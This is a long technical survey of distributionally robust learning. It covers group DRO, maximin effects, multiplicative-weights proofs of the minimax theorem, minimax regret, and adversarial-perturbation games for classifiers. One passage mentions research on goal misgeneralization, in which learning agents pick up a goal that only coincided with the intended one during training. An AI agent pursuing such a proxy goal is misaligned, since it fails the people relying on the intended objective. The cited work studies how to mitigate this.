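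The weights are hard to estimate. If two groups are almost alike, many weights give almost the same payoff. In 500 simulated data sets with two such groups, 400 examples per group and 20 features, the estimated weight on one group ranged widely between 0 and 1. When the groups differed strongly in only a few coefficients, most of the estimated weights were near 0, the edge of the permitted range. In both cases the errors in the estimated coefficients were not normally distributed, so the usual confidence intervals were unreliable.

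A direct argument shows only that the error in θ shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. Guo and colleagues improve this to √(d/n) for d features by replacing S with a quadratic approximation, for which nature's problem has a well-separated solution. The constant in their bound still grows as the groups become alike. For confidence intervals, they perturb the estimates of μ_k several hundred times, recompute the weights each time, and take the union of the resulting intervals. With enough perturbations, at least one gives weights very close to the right ones. The union's length still shrinks like 1/√n.

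### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, measure how much a linear predictor reduces the squared error compared with always predicting 0, and maximise this explained variance for the worst group. This removes the influence of noise, which adds the same amount to both errors. In the example with feature variance 1, slope β explains 2β − β² in A and 6β − β² in B. A is the worse group for every positive slope, so the best choice is β = 1, whereas minimising the largest risk gives β = 2.75.

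The minimax theorem gives the general solution. When the features have the same covariance matrix Σ in every group and group k has coefficients b_k, the learner's best reply to weights w is b = ∑_k w_k b_k, which explains a variance of bᵀΣb. Nature chooses the weights that minimize this variance, which makes b the weighted average closest to the origin, with distance measured by Σ. This closest point gives the learner's best coefficients, called the maximin effect.

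If one coefficient is 1 in every group and another varies evenly from −4 to 6, the pooled fit is (1, 1) and the maximin effect is (1, 0), which keeps only the stable effect. If two groups have slopes of −1 and 3, the maximin effect is 0, so the learner predicts 0 for every input. Meinshausen and Bühlmann take this as a warning that ordinary regression could mislead. Adding a group either leaves the maximin effect unchanged or moves it closer to the origin.

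This depends on 0 being the right benchmark. If the benchmark in the two-hospital example were slope 2, no other slope would improve on it in both hospitals, and the method would return 2. A benchmark of 0 makes sense when the realistic alternative is to predict nothing, as in forecasting financial returns.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on such a forecast, predicting the next minute's change in the euro–dollar rate from the previous five minutes of twelve futures prices, 60 predictors in all. Least squares, fitted to more than half a million observations, did well mainly at the start of the training period and much worse on later data. The maximin fit, with the training period cut into three equal blocks, performed about as well on the later data as in training. Because this is a single series, it is more an illustration of the idea than a test.

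*Magging* (2014) turns the closest-point result into a fast procedure that fits each group separately, in parallel, and then combines the estimates. When feature distributions differ, *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) measures the distance using the target population's features, so the maximin effect depends on the target. Suppose one group has coefficients (2, 0) and another has (0, 2). If both features have variance 1 in the target and are uncorrelated, the maximin effect is (1, 1). If the first feature's variance is 3 instead, the maximin effect is (0.5, 1.5).

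### Finding the solution by repeated play

With many groups or complicated predictors, the learner can approximate both the predictor and the mixture of groups at the saddle point by playing the game repeatedly. Assume all losses are between 0 and 1.

1. Start with equal weights on the groups.
2. Fit the predictor f_t that minimises the average risk under the current weights.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η R(P_k, f_t)), where η is a fixed step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
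4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds in all.

The result is the average w̄ of the weights and a randomised predictor f̄, which picks one of f₁, …, f_T at random. The update rule is a form of Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

In the original two-hospital example, equal weights give a slope of 2, with risks of 1 on A and 4 on B. With η = 0.1, the weight on B rises from 0.5 to about 0.57, and the next slope is about 2.15. The losses exceed 1, but dividing them all by a constant is equivalent to changing η. The weights stop changing only when the two risks are equal, at a slope of 2.75.

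Freund and Schapire (1996) used this kind of play to prove von Neumann's theorem in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. Their proof needs a bound on how far any group's average risk can exceed M, the learner's weighted risk averaged over the rounds. A 2026 lecture by Frederic Koehler, *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, derives a sharp version of this bound.

1. Let S be the sum over groups of exp(η × the group's total risk so far). It starts at K.
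2. In each round S grows by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(η R(P_k, f_t)). By a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding, this is at most exp(η × the weighted average risk + η²/8).
3. After T rounds, S is therefore at most K exp(ηTM + η²T/8). It is also at least exp(η × the worst group's total risk).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT, the worst group's average risk is at most M + (ln K)/(ηT) + η/8. With η = √(8 ln K / T), the excess over M is √(ln K / (2T)).

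Each group's average risk over the rounds equals its risk under f̄, so the worst-case risk of f̄ is at most M + √(ln K / (2T)).

The learner's best replies bound M from the other side. In each round f_t did at least as well against that round's weights as any fixed predictor f. Averaging over the rounds gives M ≤ Σ w̄_k R(P_k, f) for every f, so M is at most the lower value. Altogether,

upper value ≤ worst-case risk of f̄ ≤ lower value + √(ln K / (2T))

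The last term goes to zero as T grows, so the two values are equal. This second proof of the minimax theorem requires no hyperplane and no topology on the class of predictors.

For K = 10, T ≥ ln 10 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 460.5 guarantees a gap of at most 0.05, so 461 rounds suffice, with η ≈ 0.2. Freund and Schapire's 1996 bound would require about 1,930 rounds. The required number of rounds grows slowly with the number of groups, reaching only 1,382 for 1,000 groups.

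The averaging is essential. In the coin-guessing game, suppose one group always shows 0 and the other always shows 1. When the weights are unequal, the best reply is to always guess the outcome of the group with more weight, which is always wrong in the other group. The guesses alternate as the weights shift, and only their average approaches guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The learner can also check a proposed solution without knowing the value of the game. Any predictor's worst-case risk is at least the upper value, and the smallest average risk under any weights is at most the lower value. The difference between these two risks therefore bounds how far the predictor's worst-case risk is from optimal. In the two-hospital example, suppose the learner has slope 2.7 and weights 0.1 and 0.9. The slope has a worst-case risk of 3.09, and no slope has an average risk below 3.06 under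 these weights, so the worst-case risk of slope 2.7 is within 0.03 of the smallest possible.

### How many examples K groups require

The discussion so far has assumed that the group risks are known. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can only draw examples from each group, and must find a predictor whose worst-group error is within ε of the lowest that any classifier in a given class achieves. How hard the class is to learn depends on its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

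The number of examples needed is about (d + K)/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed the attainability of this rate as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) solved it in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. In each round, their algorithm updates the weights on the groups multiplicatively, and the learner fits a predictor to the weighted groups in the ordinary way. Drawing fresh data for every fit would take about d/ε² examples in each of about 1/ε² rounds, or d/ε⁴ in all, so the algorithm has to reuse examples. It also draws more examples from the groups that turn out to be hard.

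If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formula gives 44,000 examples for d = 100, K = 10 and ε = 0.05, while learning each group separately would take 400,000. Learning one predictor for all ten groups therefore takes only slightly more examples than learning a single group, which would take 40,000.

This advantage shrinks when the labels are only moderately noisy. Suppose one classifier in the class is best in every group, and each label disagrees with it with probability at most some constant below 1/2. For a single group about d/ε examples are then enough. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that K groups require about

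d/ε + K × min(1/ε², d/ε)

With the numbers above, this is 6,000 examples, compared with 2,000 for one group. The learner needs the extra examples to check that its classifier is nearly optimal in each group. For a given group, it must distinguish an error rate of, say, 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples unless it learns that group on its own. The result holds even if the learner may use a different classifier in each group.

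### Can one predictor replace the random draw?

With a convex loss, the learner doesn't need the draw, because the average of f₁, …, f_T does at least as well in every group. *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan, 2026) uses the same property in a game with weights on objectives instead of groups.

Under 0–1 loss, it matters whether the learner draws a new classifier for each prediction or draws one and keeps it. In an example from *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024), group i contains only the input x_i, always with label 1, and classifier h_i is wrong only on x_i. Choosing uniformly at random among K such classifiers for each prediction gives an error of 1/K in every group, while keeping a single classifier gives an error of 1 in one group.

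Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who must output a single member of the class can need about dK/ε² examples, which is no better than learning each group separately. A deterministic predictor from outside the class might avoid this, but it can be hard to compute. Larsen and colleagues consider pairs of groups that contain the same inputs, all labeled 1 in one group and 0 in the other. A deterministic predictor has an error of 1/2 in both groups only if it labels exactly half of the inputs 1. When there are many such pairs with overlapping inputs, the predictor must do this for every pair, and deciding whether that is possible is NP-hard even if the learner knows all the distributions. Choosing each label by a coin toss gives an error of 1/2 in every group without any computation.

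The hard case arises only when groups disagree about the label for the same features. If they agree and the number of possible inputs is finite, Larsen and colleagues give an efficient way to convert the randomised predictor into a deterministic one. Their algorithm draws one label for each input from the randomised predictor and keeps it. The errors average out over the many inputs in each group, except on very common inputs, which the algorithm finds by sampling and handles separately. The conversion needs only about K/ε² further examples.

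*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem, in which the groups are overlapping parts of one population and the features determine who belongs to them. The distribution of the label given the features is therefore the same in every group. A single deterministic predictor can compete with the best classifier for every group, using the optimal number of examples, if a computer can put the inputs in order. The guarantee weights each group's excess error by the group's share of the population, so the permitted excess for a group that makes up 1% of the population is 100 times larger than for the population as a whole.

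### What happened with deep networks

In deep learning, Group DRO usually replaces the best reply with a gradient step on the weighted loss. Training a network is not a convex problem, so the two values are no longer guaranteed to be equal, and whether the method helps is an empirical question.

Group DRO often improves accuracy in the worst group. On an income-prediction task in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 0.08, and Group DRO raised it to 0.56. One of the groups, Black people with incomes above $50,000, made up only about 1% of the data. Robust training that ignored the groups reached only 0.03. The paper's own method, which also allows for uncertainty about each group's distribution, reached 0.61.

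*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a low training loss in a minority group doesn't guarantee test accuracy there. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any group for the group weights to act on, so the method relies on regularisation to prevent this. It also requires group labels for all the training and validation data, which many data sets lack.

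The guarantee covers only mixtures of the listed groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group at test time. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, most of the methods it compared lost much of their worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, one method that had slightly beaten the paper's own on the original data dropped by about 34.7%. The paper's method also lets each group's distribution vary, which combines a finite list with the balls of the previous kind.

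The worst group can also change from one trained model to the next. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies how often a classifier's set of candidate labels includes the true one. When each group had its own threshold for including a label, the group that was most often worst was worst in only 30 to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% for a four-way tie. The theory predicts near-ties at a saddle point, where every group with positive weight has the same risk, but here they came from setting the thresholds after training, not from a robust fit.

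## What changes when the learner is judged by regret?

For the two hospitals, the slope that minimised the worst-case risk depended on how noisy the outcomes were in hospital B. A learner can avoid this by minimising the worst-case regret instead, since the regret R(P, f) − H(P) excludes the unavoidable loss H(P).

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of the difference. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The learner must predict 0.3 or 0.6 and is scored by squared error. Its regret on each distribution is measured against the better of these two predictions for that distribution.

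| Prediction | Risk if the value is always 0.1 | Risk for the fair coin | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The prediction 0.6 has the lower worst-case risk because the coin has the higher risk for both predictions, but 0.25 of that risk is the coin's variance. If the learner may predict any number, minimizing worst-case risk gives 0.5, the best prediction for the coin, and the other distribution has no influence. Minimizing worst-case regret gives 0.3, halfway between the two means, with a regret of 0.04 under each distribution.

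### Why the minimax theorems no longer apply directly

The risk is linear in P and the generalised entropy H is concave, so the regret is convex in P. But the theorems of Fan and Sion require nature's payoff to be concave or at least quasi-concave. In the two-hospital example, if hospital B makes up a share w of the mixture, the regret of slope β is (β − 1 − 2w)². For β = 2, the regret is 1 at w = 0 and at w = 1 but 0 at w = 1/2, so nature does worse by mixing the hospitals.

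If nature must pick a single distribution first, the learner replies with the Bayes predictor for it and has no regret. The lower value is therefore 0 for every Γ whose members have finite entropy, even if Γ is convex and compact. The upper value is above 0 unless, for every ε > 0, a single predictor is within ε of optimal under every distribution in Γ. The duality gap therefore equals the minimax regret, which is 1 for the two hospitals.

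### Letting nature draw the distribution at random

The repair is to let nature choose a prior π, which is a probability distribution over the members of Γ, and draw P from it. The learner knows π but not the result of the draw. Under worst-case risk, this is the same as choosing P_π, the mixture with weights π. Under regret the two differ, because the benchmark is now a learner who knows which distribution nature drew. The learner's average regret is

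E_π[R(P, f) − H(P)] = R(P_π, f) − E_π[H(P)]

This is linear in π, so the game has the right shape again. The last term doesn't depend on f, so the learner's best reply is the Bayes predictor for P_π, which leaves an average regret of

H(P_π) − E_π[H(P)]

Grünwald and Dawid identify this quantity as the expected value of information, the amount by which the learner's expected loss would fall if it learned the result of the draw. A prior that maximises this value is a least favourable prior.

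If the prior gives hospital B the weight w, the learner's lowest average regret is 4w(1 − w) + 3w − 3w = 4w(1 − w). The noise cancels, so it does not affect the answer. This regret is largest at w = 1/2, where the learner's best slope is 2. Slope 2 has a regret of (2 − 1)² = 1 in A and (2 − 3)² = 1 in B, so changing the prior does not change its average regret, and slope 2 and w = 1/2 form a saddle point. The slope of 2.75 that minimises the worst-case risk has a regret of 3.06 in A.

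*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for linear regression. The regret in a group is the squared distance between the learner's coefficients and the group's own best coefficients, weighted by the second moments of that group's features, so the spread of the features still affects the answer. If the feature in hospital A has variance 4, the regrets are 4(β − 1)² and (β − 3)², and the β that minimizes the worst-case regret moves to 5/3, where the regret is 1.78 in both hospitals.

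With a finite list of groups, the priors form a compact set, so Fan's theorem needs only the usual conditions on the learner. The theorem also applies to an infinite Γ if there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded and Γ is closed, because the regret is then continuous in P and the set of priors is compact. At a saddle point, the distributions with positive weight again tie, this time for the largest regret. If the minimax regret is positive, the prior must put weight on at least two distributions, because the learner would have no regret against a single one.

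### Two coins and a noisy channel

Under logarithmic loss, the regret of a forecast q under P is the divergence KL(P, q). If q sets the lengths of codewords, the divergence is the average number of extra symbols compared with a code designed for P. Information theorists call it redundancy and measure it in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

Suppose a coin shows 1 with probability either 0.1 or 0.9. A learner who knew the probability would lose 0.469 bits per toss on average. If the prior puts half its weight on each coin, the mixture is a fair coin, so the learner forecasts 1/2 and loses 1 bit whatever happens. The regret is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits under both coins, so this prior and forecast form a saddle point.

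The same number, 0.531 bits per use, is the capacity of a channel that carries one bit at a time and flips it 10% of the time. Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can communicate reliably. Nature's choice of coin corresponds to the bit sent, and the toss to the bit received.

The redundancy-capacity theorem extends this to any family of distributions on finitely many outcomes. The smallest worst-case redundancy equals the capacity of the channel whose input is the choice of distribution and whose output is the observation. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the result to 1970s work by Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives a derivation.

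1. The largest redundancy over the family equals the largest average redundancy over all priors, since an average can't exceed the largest of its terms.
2. The average redundancy is linear in the prior and convex in the forecast, so a minimax theorem lets nature choose the prior first.
3. The learner's best forecast is then the mixture. What remains is the mutual information between the distribution and the observation, and its maximum over priors is the definition of capacity.

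In the second step, Sion's theorem applies only after one excludes the forecasts that make the divergence infinite.

The two coins have the same entropy, so worst-case risk would also lead to a forecast of 1/2. The two criteria give different forecasts when one coin is noisier. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017), which extends the theorem to another family of divergences, uses a channel that corresponds to one coin that always shows 0 and one fair coin. The best forecast for worst-case regret gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.2, and its regret is log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.322 bits under both coins. The least favourable prior gives the fair coin a weight of 0.4. Worst-case risk leads to a forecast of 1/2, which has a regret of one bit under the coin that always shows 0.

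Regret also behaves differently as data accumulate. If the learner forecasts three tosses of the same coin, with bias 0.1 or 0.9, and sees each result before the next forecast, the minimax regret is 0.862 bits in total, or 0.287 per toss. The total never exceeds 1 bit, however many tosses there are, because an equal mixture of the two coins gives every sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it. For a lower bound, *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* uses the fact that if M distributions can be reliably told apart from the data, the redundancy is at least about log₂ M.

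The fall in minimax regret as the sample grows depends on the learner committing to a rule for using the data before seeing them. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) points out that the regret would not fall if nature could choose a new worst case for each observed sample.

Neri Merhav and Meir Feder showed in 1995 that any forecast has redundancy close to the capacity or above it on most distributions, not just a few awkward ones. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) reviews the result. Let C be the capacity, take any forecast q, and let S be the set of distributions on which q has redundancy at most (1 − ε)C. If a least favourable prior exists, it gives S a probability of at most 2^(−εC).

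1. The mixture over the whole prior has redundancy C on almost all of S.
2. That mixture is at least b times the mixture over S alone, so its redundancy exceeds that of the smaller mixture by at most log₂(1/b).
3. The smaller mixture is the best forecast for S on average, so its average redundancy there is no more than that of q, which is at most (1 − ε)C.
4. Therefore C ≤ (1 − ε)C + log₂(1/b), which rearranges to the bound.

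If C is 10 bits, any forecast has a redundancy of 5 bits or less on at most about 3% of the distributions, weighted by this prior.

### Other losses and infinite families

Grünwald and Dawid carry the theorem over to other losses. Their Theorem 9.1 requires

- a tight family of distributions;
- entropies with a common lower bound, and a finite upper bound over all mixtures of the family;
- a Bayes predictor for every mixture, with risks that behave well in the limit, as in their Theorem 6.4.

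The upper and lower values of the game with priors are then equal and finite, and some predictor attains the minimax regret. A least favourable prior may not exist, because priors whose values approach the supremum can converge to a limit outside the permitted set.

Subtracting a fixed reference predictor's loss from every predictor's loss leaves all regrets unchanged and can make infinite entropies finite, so the entropy conditions are less restrictive than they look. For logarithmic loss, if all the distributions have densities relative to a common measure, tightness is enough for an optimal forecast to exist. David Haussler proved essentially this result in 1997. Whenever the minimax regret is finite, it equals the largest mutual information.

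Even when the family is a continuum, the least favourable prior usually puts all its weight on isolated members. If a coin may have any bias from 0 to 1 and the learner forecasts one toss, the prior puts half its weight on the coin that always shows 0 and half on the coin that always shows 1. As the sample grows, the prior for a well-behaved family approaches a smooth density known as Jeffreys' prior.

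### Learning from samples

Agarwal and Zhang study a learner who has n examples from one distribution and wants low regret under a finite list of others, none of which makes any outcome more than B times as likely as it is under the first. They prove that the learner's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest possible by order B/√n. With squared error and a convex class of predictors, the excess is of order B/n if some predictor is nearly optimal under every distribution on the list. In the same setting, the excess in worst-case risk can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n. Regret is easier to estimate because the difference between the losses of two similar predictors fluctuates less than either loss.

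They compute the solution with the repeated play described for groups, but update the weights using the regret instead of the risk. Their reformulation assumes that drawing a predictor at random does no better than using the best single one, which is true for a convex class and a convex loss but not in general. It fails in their example, where predicting 0.6 with probability 1/8 and 0.3 otherwise has a worst-case regret of 0.026, compared with 0.03 for the best single prediction. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) uses a related method to choose between medical treatments. Each player repeatedly responds to the average of the other's past moves.

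Medicine also has a case where worst-case risk is hard to define from the data. In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2024) want to predict how much a treatment would help a given patient in a new population, using studies from several sites. They assume that the new population's average effect, as a function of the patient's features, is a mixture of the sites' functions, and that the new population's distribution of features is known. The risk includes a noise term, which is how much individual effects vary around their average. The data don't reveal this term because no patient both receives and forgoes the treatment, but the regret doesn't contain it.

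The regret is then the average squared distance between the learner's function and the true one, so the solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the sites' functions. The centre is a weighted average of those functions, and the sites with positive weight are all equally far from it. A learner can compute it from the fitted functions without access to patient records. However, one unusual site can move the centre a long way. Nine sites with slope 1 and one with slope 3 give slope 2, the same as one site with each slope.

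### Regret over a Wasserstein ball

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, also consider the newsvendor, who here buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is roughly normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and Γ is a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 10 around the empirical distribution of a sample of 1,000 values.

| What the newsvendor optimises | Order | Lowest expected profit in Γ | Largest regret in Γ |
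|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit on the sample | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Unsold papers cost little and missed sales cost a lot, so minimising the largest regret leads to a larger order than maximising worst-case profit does. The larger order lowers worst-case profit by 1.02 and the largest regret by 5.72. Two distributions attain the largest regret under this order, one with lower demand and one with higher demand, as expected, since the prior needs at least two members.

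Ordinary training often remains optimal when the learner is judged by regret. When predicting a single number under squared error, the regret is the squared distance from the prediction to the true mean. Distributions in a type-2 ball of radius r can have means up to r above or below the sample mean, so the sample mean is optimal for every r, with a worst-case regret of r². Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that ordinary training is likewise optimal for all losses that are jointly quadratic in the decision and the data and strictly convex in the decision. Regression with uncertain features is not covered, because the features multiply the coefficients before squaring. For other smooth losses with a unique best fit to the sample, the optimal decision moves away from that fit more slowly than in proportion to the radius, whereas under worst-case risk it typically moves in proportion.

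When the loss has kinks or the radius is large, the two answers can differ, and the problem becomes hard. Worst-case regret is the maximum of E_P[ℓ(θ, Z) − ℓ(β, Z)] over both the distribution P and a rival decision β. For a fixed rival this is a worst-case risk, which is often easy to compute, but the best rival changes with P. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, for a type-1 ball and losses that are the largest of several linear functions, evaluating the worst-case regret of even one decision is NP-hard, while worst-case risk is tractable.

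An earlier method by Cho and Yang exchanges a minimum and a maximum inside the formula for the worst-case regret. The exchange can raise the value, so the result is only an upper bound, which is still NP-hard to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet's bound is a convex programme. If the data and decisions are bounded and the loss is the largest of several linear functions with no terms that multiply data by decisions, their bound overestimates the worst-case regret by at most 2Lr, where L is the steepest slope of the loss as the data vary.

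Ex-post regret avoids the difficulty with convexity by comparing the learner with someone who knows the outcome itself, not just its distribution. This benchmark's loss depends only on the outcome, so the expected regret is linear in P and the original minimax theorems apply without a prior. If the outcome is a label or a number that the learner could predict perfectly in hindsight, the benchmark's loss is 0 and the expected regret is the risk.

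Judging the learner by regret does change other decisions. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) considers costs that are linear in the decision and a type-1 ball of radius r. The worst-case expected regret then equals the expected regret under the reference distribution plus r times the distance from the decision to the farthest permitted one. Suppose the decision x lies between 0 and 1 and costs wx, where w has mean 0.1 under the reference distribution. Minimising the worst-case cost always gives x = 0, but minimising the worst-case regret gives x = 1/2 once r exceeds 0.1. Finding the farthest permitted decision is NP-hard in general, but easy given a list of the corners of the permitted set.

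### Choosing between risk and regret

The case for regret is strongest when one predictor can do well everywhere. In the earlier example with two types of patient, worst-case risk was the same whether the prediction for type B was b = 0.5 or b = 0.9. Regret favors b = 0.9, because only a = 0.5 with b = 0.9 has zero regret for every mix of patients. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret to agents that learn by trial and error and may pick up a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. It proves that a policy is within ε of optimal for every mix of environments exactly when its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. This equivalence can hold only if some policy is optimal in every environment, which makes the minimum zero. A predictor that can't see which hospital a patient is in has no such guarantee.

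One reason to judge the learner by risk is that patients bear the loss. With slope 2, patients in hospital B face a risk of 4, compared with 3.06 under the slope that minimises the worst-case risk. The learner isn't to blame for the noise in B, but the patients there still suffer its consequences, so someone who cares most about the worst-off has a reason to favour them. A bound on regret also doesn't guarantee that the loss is acceptable.

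Another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows a further weakness of regret. The second and third predictors differ only slightly under P₁, by 0.01 in the table.

| Predictor | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Regret selects f₂, although f₃ is almost as good under P₁ and far better under P₂. If we delete f₁, which neither criterion selects, the worst-case regret of f₃ falls to 0.01 while that of f₂ stays at 0.5, so regret now selects f₃. Worst-case risk selects f₃ both times, because its ranking of two predictors never depends on which others are available. A learner who minimises regret therefore has to justify both the choice of Γ and the class of predictors that sets the benchmark.

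## Does the order matter when an attacker can perturb the inputs?

The learner has a real opponent when someone changes the inputs after training to make the classifier fail. Several theorems about this game seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about the number of labels, the classifiers the learner may use, and whether the attacker is penalized for changing an input.

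### Adversarial risk as a worst case over distributions

The attacker knows the classifier f and the true label of each input x, and may replace x with any x′ within a distance ε. The adversarial risk is the expected loss after the worst such change:

R_ε(f) = E[ sup over x′ within ε of X of ℓ(f(x′), Y) ]

Under 0–1 loss, this is the probability that f gives the wrong label to at least one input within ε of X.

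Here the supremum is inside the expectation, whereas worst-case risk is a supremum over whole distributions. The two agree if Γ is the set of all distributions that result from moving each input by at most ε and keeping its label. This set is a ball in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any probability mass may move, while the Wasserstein balls described earlier limit an average. No distribution in the ball has a higher risk than R_ε(f), because each input has moved to some x′ within ε. Moving each input to an x′ within ε where the loss is arbitrarily close to its supremum gives a distribution in the ball whose risk is arbitrarily close to R_ε(f).

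The last step requires choosing an x′ for every x in a measurable way, and early work often skipped this. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that the set of points within ε of a Borel set need not be Borel, but that its probability is still well defined. They also show that the two definitions of adversarial risk agree for every classifier whose decision region is a Borel set.

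*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the ball is convex and weakly compact for input spaces such as ordinary Euclidean space, so nature's side doesn't prevent Fan's and Sion's theorems from applying. Under 0–1 loss, however, the theorems don't cover a learner who has to commit to a deterministic rule, as in the coin-guessing game.

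### Two attacks on the same classifier

Suppose the labels −1 and 1 are equally likely, and the input X is normal with variance 1 and a mean equal to the label. The best classifier predicts the sign of X and errs 15.9% of the time. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5, this classifier's adversarial risk is 30.9%.

The attacker can reach an error rate of 30.9% by moving every input with label 1 down by 0.5 and every input with label −1 up by 0.5. The two means are then 0.5 and −0.5. Predicting the sign of x is still optimal and gives this error rate, so this attack and this classifier form a saddle point.

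The attacker can also raise the error to 30.9% by moving only the inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie within 0.5 of zero, shifting each by 0.5 so that it crosses the boundary. After this attack, every input between 0 and 0.5 has label −1, and every input between −0.5 and 0 has label 1. The attack is worst for this classifier but not least favourable, because a learner who knew of it would reverse the guesses between −0.5 and 0.5 and err only 6.7% of the time.

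### When attacks cost something

In the first attack, the attacker moves many inputs that it can't push across the boundary. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, call the resulting equilibrium trivial and the attacker unrealistic. They subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, equal to λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, where λ is between 0 and 1. The attacker then leaves alone any input whose predicted label it can't change.

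This is the second attack, and it removes the equilibrium. For any classifier, the attacker's best reply moves the correctly classified examples out of a strip next to the boundary, so the classifier is no longer the best reply to the attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack is a saddle point in the penalised game. Their result is for two labels, classifiers that take the sign of a continuous function, and data that can fall anywhere in the input space.

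They conclude that the upper value is strictly larger than the lower one. The absence of a saddle point alone doesn't imply this gap, as the earlier examples with a missing optimum showed.

### The theorems side by side

Without a penalty, the theorems are more favourable. Meunier and colleagues let the learner draw a classifier at random from a given class and prove that the minimax and maximin values are equal. Pydi and Jog prove equality for deterministic classifiers if the learner may use any measurable rule. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extends the equality to the surrogate losses used in training.

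| Theorem | Labels | Learner's choices | Attacker | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Two | Signs of continuous functions | Pays for attacks | No saddle point |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any finite number | Random draw from a given class, bounded loss | Pays nothing | Equal values, least favourable attack |
| Pydi and Jog | Two | Any measurable rule, 0–1 loss | Pays nothing | Equal values, saddle point |
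| Frank and Niles-Weed | Two | Any measurable score, decreasing loss | Pays nothing | Equal values, saddle point |

Meunier and colleagues apply Fan's minimax theorem to randomised classifiers. They need the loss to be upper semicontinuous in the input, which for 0–1 loss means counting a score of exactly zero as an error. A best randomised classifier exists if the class is finite. For infinite classes, they require a compact set of parameters and a loss that is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, which 0–1 loss usually is not.

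Letting the learner randomise doesn't change the lower value, so the duality gap for deterministic classifiers is exactly what the learner gains by randomising. Pydi and Jog's theorem implies that this gain is zero when there are two labels and the learner can use any classification rule.

### Why two labels don't need a random classifier

Meunier and colleagues give an example in which randomising helps. Half the data are at 0 with label −1, a quarter are at −1 with label 1, and a quarter are at 1 with label 1. The attacker may move inputs by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers. One predicts label 1 when x < −1/2, and the other predicts label 1 when x > 1/2.

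Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. Choosing between them with equal probability lowers the risk to 3/4, because the attacker has to move the inputs at 0 to either −1 or 1, and either move fools only one of the two classifiers. The attacker can still move the inputs at −1 and 1 to 0, where both classifiers are wrong.

But a classifier that always predicts −1 has an adversarial risk of only 1/2. The random classifier looked good because the class of classifiers was so small.

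This always happens with two labels. Let p(x) be the probability that a random classifier guesses label 1 at x, and suppose the attacker knows p but not the outcome of the draw. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, let A_t be the set of inputs where p(x) > t. The classifier that guesses 1 on A_t and −1 elsewhere is deterministic.

1. If the true label is −1, the attacker moves x to where p is largest within ε. The chance of an error is that largest value.
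2. That value is also the fraction of thresholds t that lie below it. These are the thresholds for which A_t contains a point within ε of x, so that the attacker can fool the deterministic classifier.
3. The same holds for inputs with label 1, using 1 − p.
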